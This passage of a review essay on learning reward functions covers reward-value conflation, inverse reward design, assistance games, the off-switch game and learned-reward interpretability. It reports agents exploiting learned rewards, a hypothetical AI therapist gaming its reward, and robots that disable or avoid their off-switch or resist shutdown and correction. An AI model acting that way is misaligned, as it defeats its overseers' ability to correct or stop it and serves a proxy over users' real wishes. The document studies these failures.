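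$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ only allow for a different scale and starting point. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At 0.1 the learned reward is nine parts reward to one part value, and at 1 it is value alone.

Their main example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the intermediate state −1, and the final state a large reward $M$. In the common state, the action "move" has only a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking the agent out of that state. In the intermediate state, "move" always leads to the final state, after which the agent returns to the common state. The action "stay" keeps the agent in the common or the intermediate state.

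Suppose a climber waits in a valley for good weather, spends an unpleasant day on the ascent, enjoys a day on the summit and goes back down. A day on the summit is worth 20, a day on the ascent −1 and a day in the valley 0. The weather is good enough for her to leave on one day in 50. A round trip takes 52 days on average, 50 in the valley and one each on the ascent and the summit. Its total reward is 19, or about 0.37 a day.

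Now suppose that the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 for a day on the ascent instead of −1. For any reward function, one of three simple policies is optimal, so it is enough to compare those:

| Policy | Days on the summit | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave the valley | None | 0 | 0 |
| Climb whenever possible | 1 in 52 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
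| Stay on the ascent forever | None | −1 | 1 |

A machine planning with the learned reward would keep the climber on the slope forever, which is the worst possible policy. The summit is still worth 20 times as much as a day on the slope, but she can be there only one day in 52, while she can be on the slope every day.

A small degree of conflation is enough to trap the climber. Being on the ascent has a value 18.27 higher than being in the valley, because the long wait is over and the summit is a day away. Even a small share of that difference, mixed into the reward, outweighs the penalty of 1. By the conditions that Marklund and colleagues derive in the extended version of their paper, the climber is trapped when the degree of conflation is above about 0.07, and the machine's plan is perfect below that. The learned reward in the table has a degree of about 0.10.

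Their first theorem generalises the example. However small the degree of conflation, the policy that maximises the learned reward is the worst possible one if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With a degree of only 0.01, a summit worth 150 and a 1 in 500 chance of leaving the valley are enough. For fixed values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, though, a sufficiently small degree of conflation does no harm.

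### Why comparisons teach value

The usual IRL models allow for foresight, because the Q-values that drive the demonstrator's choices include future reward. The most common way of learning a reward from comparisons does not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it for tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Three processes run side by side:

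1. The agent acts, and trains on the current learned reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A neural network adjusts the learned reward to fit all the answers so far.

The third process needs a behavioural model that links reward to answers. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, Christiano and colleagues assume that

$$P(\sigma^1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^1} \hat r}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^1} \hat r + \exp \sum_{\sigma^2} \hat r}$$

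where each sum adds up the reward within the clip. What happens after the clip ends plays no part. (They also assume that a tenth of the answers are random.)

This formula describes people's judgments poorly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but almost everyone would prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer.

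Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people instead add up the reward in the clip and the value they attach to its last state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

Marklund and colleagues call this sum the bootstrapped return. They prove that if people choose by it while the algorithm assumes the standard formula, the learned reward equals value plus a constant. This result holds when each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data.

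In the proof, both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The algorithm models the choice as depending on the difference in reward between those states, so it learns their values as their rewards.

Suppose someone compares a step from the ascent to the summit with a day of staying on the ascent. The true rewards of the two end states differ by 21, so the standard formula predicts that she will choose the summit practically every time. But their values differ by only 1.37, because a climber on the ascent can still reach the summit tomorrow. She therefore chooses the summit only about 80% of the time, and the algorithm assigns the ascent nearly as high a reward. The learned rewards are 0 for the valley, 18.27 for the ascent and 19.63 for the summit. Under these rewards, staying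 on the ascent earns 18.27 a day, while climbing whenever possible earns 0.73. With a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the valley, the learned rewards lead to the worst policy whenever the summit is worth more than 1.02, which covers almost every case where the climb is worthwhile.

Longer clips contain more real reward, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect the same severe failure in that case, but their theorem covers only single steps.

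### The difference from potential shaping

Potential shaping also puts value into the reward, but it is harmless here because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. If we shape the climber's true reward with her values, she gains 18.27 when she starts the ascent and another 1.37 when she reaches the summit, then loses all of it when she returns to the valley. Another day on the slope adds nothing, so its reward is still −1, whereas conflation rewards her for each day she spends in a valuable state.

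In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each approach. An equal penalty for moving away would have cancelled the gain.

Whether learning from comparisons produces the harmless or the harmful kind depends on how people judge the clips. Knox and colleagues assume that people judge by regret, meaning how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best ones available. If so, an algorithm that uses the standard formula learns each action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. The exact advantage is the true reward shaped by value, so the same policies remain the best when it is used as the reward. For the climber, another day on the slope has an advantage of −1.37 and moving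 on has an advantage of 0.

Regret and bootstrapped return both count the value of where a clip ends, but regret also takes into account where it began. Suppose one clip shows a robot standing idle beside a treasure, and another shows a robot that starts far away, walks straight towards the treasure and is still some distance from it at the end. Someone who judges by the final position prefers the first clip, and the robot learns from her that standing near treasure is good, whereas someone who judges the decisions prefers the second, and the robot learns that standing idle is bad. We can't tell which kind of judge someone is by showing her clips that start in the same place.

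*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper by Knox and others, found that regret predicts real people's choices better than summed reward does. Its main comparison does not settle whether people fully allow for the starting point. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret, on the grounds that people may prefer a clip because of the value of its last state.

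Even if people judge by regret, errors in learning it can cause trouble when an agent treats the learned advantages as rewards. The best action in every state should have an advantage of exactly 0. If errors make the rewards around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent can circle forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 tests, and in 73 of those the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Treating advantages as rewards is therefore often harmless, though Knox and colleagues warn against relying on that.

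### Evidence from games

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play the game using a learned reward that they no longer updated. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues present this as conflating a means with an end, since the learned reward rose as the agent climbed, but reaching the top rung is only a means of getting the key.

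The ladder example is weaker evidence than it looks. Ibarz and colleagues appear to have trained that reward on simulated answers, which came from the game's own score and involved no anticipation. They mention the learned reward's imprecise timing as another cause. An answer about a 1.7-second clip doesn't show which moment in it was good, so the network can also credit the moments before the points arrive. The agent then fails in the same way, even if the people giving the answers never looked ahead.

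Their experiments with human judges support the argument better. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. The judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour. The researchers had told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in the clip, so such an instruction may not stop people from rewarding means.

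### When the harm is severe

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the three-state example that make conflation so damaging:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The diner's case probably lacks the first feature, because good health can last for years. A machine whose reward function included both vegetables and health would serve her food she dislikes, but it would have no reason to keep her from being healthy.

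Therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder may have both features. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion such as hand-washing for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. Suppose a company trains an AI therapist on a reward learned from comparisons between transcripts of such sessions. The learned reward would probably credit each short abstention. A cured patient stops coming, so the system would get the most reward by asking for one-minute abstentions indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning company to notice and correct this, but they point out that the system might then optimize for some other intermediate step.

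The last example is an agent that a person wants to shut down. Researchers have long worried that an agent might resist shutdown because staying on helps it achieve almost any other goal. Conflating means with ends can lead to the same behaviour in a different way. If the learned reward function rewards each step towards shutdown, the agent has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever finishing.

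The therapist and shutdown cases are thought experiments, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to later work. They concede that their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Separating the two

One way to avoid the problem is to compare clips that end in the same state. The value of that state then cancels, and only the reward along the way can explain the preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead compares whole trajectories, which leave no future to anticipate, but this makes it harder to tell which steps made one trajectory better.

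Marklund and Van Roy keep ordinary clips and change the behavioural model. Their algorithm fits a reward function and a separate value function to the same answers, then uses only the reward function. The value function captures what people expect to happen next, even if they are wrong. To test this, they simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she thought every corner was close to the goal. The two gave different answers, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

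On a grid of 25 squares, learning took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues' judges took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate the comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours. Learning was slower when the values were large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

The method also works if people judge a clip only by what it shows, because the fitted value function is then zero everywhere. It can fail if they judge by regret and have false beliefs. Someone who thinks the robot can pass through the left wall will approve when it walks into that wall, and the algorithm will learn a reward for doing so. Marklund and Van Roy still expect comparisons to need weaker assumptions than IRL to separate goals from beliefs. A clip shows the person an outcome, so her answer gives some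 evidence of whether she likes it, whereas an action shows only what she expected to work.

Another safeguard is to keep collecting people's comparisons during training. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of the reward only when they stopped updating it. While the comparisons continued, people could mark down an agent that had got stuck, and the reward changed accordingly. Tien and colleagues also added new comparisons during training in their robot tasks, but without the same success. New comparisons also help only if the judges recognise the behaviour as a failure, and a short clip of a patient resisting washing his hands for a minute looks like progress.

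## Can a designer's instructions be read as evidence of what the designer wants?

The company with the AI therapist wants its patients to recover. It supplies comparisons between transcripts, and the reward function that fits them best may reward every minute without hand-washing. So what a designer wants, what she writes or demonstrates, and what fits her data best can be three different things. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises the reward function she wrote, and maximum entropy IRL searches for the one that best fits her demonstrations. Other methods treat whatever she supplies as evidence about what she wants, and estimate how much can be inferred from it.

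### Inverse reward design

A reward function that someone writes by hand usually works in the situations she thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should read it with those situations in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she really wants in the training environment. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights she wrote, $w^*$ for the weights that express what she wants, $\tilde M$ for the training environment and $\phi(\xi)$ for the features of a path $\xi$. Then

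$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

This is Boltzmann rationality again, except that the designer now chooses a reward function instead of an action. The robot inverts the formula with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

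Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written.

Suppose Alice, an engineer, tests her robot on a map with only dirt and grass. The dirt path to the target takes 6 steps. A shortcut takes 4 steps, 3 of them on grass. Alice could write a reward function that ignores grass, which would send the robot along the shortcut, but she writes one that penalises grass, which sends it along the dirt.

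The robot starts with a reward of −1 for each step. It assigns a 50% probability to each step on grass lowering the reward by another 2, and 50% to grass making no difference. If grass lowers the reward, the dirt path is worth −6 and the short cut −10, so with $\beta = 1$ Alice would write the penalty 98% of the time. If grass makes no difference, the values are −6 and −4, and she would write it only 12% of the time. Seeing the penalty therefore raises the probability that she cares about grass from 50% to 89%.

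The reward function Alice wrote contains no such evidence about lava. Neither training path crosses lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere it appears in the formula. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change, even though Alice's function implicitly gives lava a weight of 0.

Now the robot has to cross a new map, where the direct route takes 4 steps and includes one lava square, and a detour takes 8. Suppose it has three equally likely candidates for the value of lava:

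| Route | Lava costs 10 | Lava is neutral | Lava earns 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward function literally will drive into the lava. So will a robot that treats the true reward function as uncertain but maximises the average reward, because this gives the same plan as maximising a single, averaged reward function. Uncertainty makes the robot careful only if it plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

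Adding the same amount to every path's reward normally doesn't change which path a robot chooses. In worst-case planning it can, because the amount may differ between candidate reward functions and so change which one is the worst case. If we measured all rewards relative to the lava route, that route would score 0 under every candidate, while the detour would score 6, −4 or −14. Since the detour's worst score is below 0, the cautious robot would choose the lava. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in training, which contains no lava.

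Their main experiment used random maps and counted how often the robot's path touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot had a separate input for each type of terrain, their method reliably kept it off the lava. The method also helped when two sensors agreed throughout training, like the brake and the dashboard light, but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

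In a harder version, each square gave the robot 50 noisy numbers, none of which stood for lava. A simulated designer fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of safe terrain. The cautious robot still avoided the lava, because reward functions that penalised lava's unfamiliar numbers fitted the training behaviour equally well. Every method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The cautious robot had to learn from behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. This made it harder to find a linear reward function that matched the behaviour and to judge how uncertain that function was.

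The cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases, but they did not test this, and all their designers were simulated. The method also assumes that the designer chose a reward that works in the training environment. The therapy company's reward already fails there, so a robot that assumed a competent designer would take it as good evidence that the company wanted endless one-minute exercises.

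### Assistance games

A designer who is still present can also teach the robot directly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt their reward function. First, a robot that learned from watching people get their morning coffee would want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by giving it the aim of maximising the person's reward. Second, IRL assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot. A good teacher would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

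They therefore describe the situation as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the robot's. Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes what she wants. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible $\theta$, and updates it as she acts. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because both get more reward when the robot knows $\theta$.

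Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use office supplies to show why a good demonstration may not be the best action. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. She acts first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It has a uniform prior over $\theta$ and uses ordinary IRL, so it assumes that she simply makes the most valuable pair. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$:

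| She makes | Value of her items | Robot's estimate of $\theta$ | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), but the IRL robot expects this only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. So people who understand the robot have a reason to act differently from how it assumes they will.

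In a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, the robot used maximum entropy IRL to learn from one of two simulated teachers. The expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, while the other teacher chose a path to show the robot what was valuable, visiting several good areas if necessary. The robot lost less reward after learning from the second teacher. It learned best when it modelled the teacher as moderately noisy. It learned nothing if it modelled the teacher as random, and if it modelled the teacher as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

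Real people also seem to teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a user study in which participants did better with a robot built to treat their actions as teaching than with an IRL robot, and most preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same with both. One said she had picked her ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with both robots.

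A robot that misses such hints can become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks already stand on top of each other. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants shape 1 and puts her block at the side. That is the only correct move for shape 1, but it is also one of two equally good moves for shape 2. If $b$ is the robot's prior probability for shape 1, an IRL robot that assumes a perfectly rational person updates it to

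$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.2$, this gives only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape 2. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side, again completing shape 2. Whenever $b$ is below a third, the robot completes the wrong shape whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that a person chooses her move with its reaction in mind. If she wanted shape 2, she would put her block on top, because that move fits no other goal. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean shape 1, and in the limit of perfect rationality it becomes certain of this whatever its prior. She needs no extra move to send this signal, since placing the block at the side is also a correct move. But someone who wants shape 2 and starts at the side without thinking about the robot will now get the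 wrong shape. Earlier researchers had worried about this dependence on how people really behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least lets the person steer the outcome, but they tested it only with simulated people.

### When a machine defers

The same uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off.

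Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to its plan being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, letting her decide is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, because she stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, and gains as long as it assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

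But people make mistakes. If she judges correctly 90% of the time, deferring is worth 6, which is still better than acting. If the robot is 95% sure of its plan, though, acting is worth 9 and deferring only 8.5, so the robot has a reason to disable its switch. In this example, it defers only when it thinks her judgement is more likely to be right than its plan. A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

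A robot that is completely certain defers only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the robot estimates the person's preferences from what she communicates, and warns against learning methods that don't represent uncertainty. The result doesn't depend on a particular model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot does.

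More uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer, but too much makes it less useful, because a robot that ignores what it knows about its user can't identify which plans are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of plans to choose from.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

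All these guarantees assume that the robot's prior allows for what the person wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programmer makes a sign error. A plan is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, the programmer has typed $2 + 52\theta$. This robot can still learn from the person that $\theta$ is 1, but it values the plan at 2 or 54 depending on $\theta$, so it prefers the plan either way, and no order or shutdown command changes its choice. When $\theta$ is 1, which happens for 5% of all robots, the person loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all robots, more than she can gain on average from all the other cases together.

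Carey's partial remedy is a shutdown command that the robot must obey whatever it believes. The person can then order the safe alternative and shut down any robot that disobeys. This strategy scores an average of 0.9. A faulty robot may still avoid places where she can give the command. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but either working robots shut down too, or the reward failed as soon as avoiding the command gave any advantage. Even so, one small shutdown mechanism is easier to check than a prior over everything a person might want.

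Some errors in the prior are safer than others. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out features that matter to the person, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant ones. The robot with irrelevant features still did better for the person than a robot that always obeyed. So a designer who is unsure whether a feature matters has a reason to include it, although irrelevant features make it easier to learn a reward that depends on the wrong thing.

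Critics of assistance games also object that deference ends once the machine has learned all it can, a problem known as fully updated deference. A machine that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can act later on what it learns. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot can learn only from the person's decision about the switch. They concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

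Defenders reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. But this requires a method that leads to the truth given enough evidence, and behaviour alone doesn't provide one without assumptions about people. The remaining uncertainty offers no protection either, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their 2016 paper on cooperative IRL that a robot that expects no further information does best by acting on its average estimate of the reward, just as if it were certain that estimate was correct. Assistance games therefore give good reason to expect a machine to defer while it is still learning from people. After that, the designer has to rely on the prior or on a separate shutdown mechanism.

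### Solving assistance games in practice

Assistance games are also computationally hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to planning for a single agent that can't see part of the state. This is exponentially easier than the general problem for two players with private information, but it is still very hard. For years, researchers solved only games with a handful of possible goals.

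Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. Even with extra help, it built only 7% of the house.

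AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each place, what the person will do next, which action is promising and how well things will go. The search uses the first two predictions to simulate what would follow from each action.

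Training also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a network to imitate them and combined it with planning, so that it built at a human pace. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the usual training of language models. One predicted the builder's next action, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated person, on houses that were not used in training:

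| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

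The experiment shows that a very large number of goals is no longer an obstacle in itself. But the goals were all houses from one collection, and the simulator had access to the right answer during training, so the assistant's prior was close to ideal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging at the end whether the task is done. This training would give an assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user. How well the assistant served real users would depend on the list of tasks and on the judge.

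*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times while the person's wishes change. It gives efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would earn, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which is unlikely. This limit is for the worst case, and special games can be much easier. In games where every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward, like the one with the four blocks, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm finds the best strategies about as quickly as if the robot knew the goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' assistant also observes the reward after every round, so in practice someone would have to tell it how well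 it had done.

### Data alignment and task alignment

Finding a policy that performs the task may be enough, even if the reward function remains uncertain. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish data alignment, in which a reward function fits the demonstrations, from task alignment. They describe a task by the set of acceptable policies. A reward function is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. The function that best fits the demonstrations can fail this test because the demonstrations are few, they come from a different environment, or several functions fit equally well.

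Their method, PAGAR, keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator does nearly as well as possible, and looks for a policy that does well under all of them. It trains two policies and a reward function in turn:

1. Train the "antagonist" policy to score as high as it can under the current reward function.
2. Train the "protagonist", the policy that the user will eventually get, on the same function.
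3. Change the reward function to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if it no longer fits the demonstrations well enough.

The protagonist minimises its largest regret over all the candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, for example, demonstrations with the coin at the end of the level fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". Suppose the coin is moved elsewhere, and each goal is worth 10, or 9 if the agent takes time to do both. Running straight to the end has a regret of 10 if the coin was the goal, and stopping at the coin has a regret of 10 if the end was. Doing both has a regret of 1 in either case, so the agent gets the coin and reaches the end without learning which goal was right.

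Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable if the candidates include reward functions that are aligned with the task and clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and if some policy does fairly well under all the candidates. Clear separation is more likely for tasks that simply succeed or fail.

They tested PAGAR in small mazes where the agent sees only a little of its surroundings. With ten demonstrations, or only one, it learned good policies from less experience than the standard methods it was built on. It also outperformed them when the agent had to learn in mazes that differed from the demonstrated one. The gains were smaller on simulated robots that learned only from recorded data, where the scores measure the policy and not the candidate reward functions. Adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the score from 106.9 to 111.2 on one robot, from 80.8 to 92.9 on another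 and from 113.3 to 121 on a third, and made no difference on a fourth.

Minimising regret also differs from the caution that kept Alice's robot out of the lava. With the same three candidates, the direct route has a regret of at most 6, while the detour has a regret of 14 if lava is worth 10. A robot that minimised its largest regret would therefore drive into the lava. Its designer could prevent this by ruling out the candidate in which lava is valuable, but only if she anticipated that the robot might encounter lava.

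Someone also has to decide how well a reward function must fit the demonstrations to remain a candidate. A limit that is too strict may exclude every function aligned with the task, and one that is too loose admits so many that no policy can do well under all of them. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict limit and adjusting it according to how the trained policy performs. Whoever adjusts it has to judge whether the policy does what she wants, and that judgement adds information that the demonstrations did not contain.

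## How can a learned reward function be inspected and tested?

If an agent trained on a learned reward behaves badly, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. Training an agent is also slow, and nobody can repeat it for every environment where the reward might later be used. Distances between reward functions, such as EPIC and STARC, avoid these problems, but they need a true reward for comparison, and people learn rewards because they can't write the true one down.

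Goals may also be easier to understand than the means of achieving them, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. In an example they borrow from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor whose friend is taking him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. More capable agents will probably have more complicated policies, while the goals people give them should stay about as complicated as before. However, even if the goal a person has in mind is simple, a neural network trained to represent it may be hard to interpret.

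### What changes the reward

Michaud and colleagues tried three tools. Gradient saliency computes how much the reward would change if each pixel of the input changed slightly. Occlusion mapping blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Both suggest which parts of the input matter, and the researchers tested these suggestions with the third tool, hand-made inputs. The networks had learned to predict the true reward from labelled recordings of an expert, which is easier than learning from noisy human behaviour.

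In their first environment, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal block, which is either in the top left or the bottom right corner. It earns 1 for stepping onto the block and 0 otherwise. The network receives a picture from before each step and one from after it. The program that computes the true reward finds the block in the first picture and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But the saliency maps showed that the network responded almost only to the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. In training, the shortcut always gave the right answer, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Hand-made pictures confirmed the guess:

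| Second picture | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent on one goal block, another visible | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent on one goal block, many others visible | 1 | Negative |

Michaud and colleagues then put a goal block in both corners and trained new agents. The learned reward was now about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative for everything else, so nearly all its values were wrong. Yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned more than anything else. They also imagined, but did not build, an environment where the learned reward would fail. It would include an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The agent would head for that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

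They found another shortcut in Seaquest, a video game about a submarine. The occlusion maps showed that the network mainly used the score display. In Seaquest the displayed score changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network only had to notice that some digits had changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the display changes one step too late to help, and the network followed the ball instead. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier. They also trained agents with and without the display:

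| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display reduced the return of agents trained on the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout. If a stable output meant a more reliable reward, the drop should have been larger in Seaquest. The agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the learned reward does not account for all of the loss.

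Saliency and occlusion show what changes the reward, but they don't show what changes the agent's behaviour. They treat every change in the output as equally important, even a change of scale, which doesn't affect behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the values very little but send the agent somewhere else. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security.

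### Simplifying a reward before reading it

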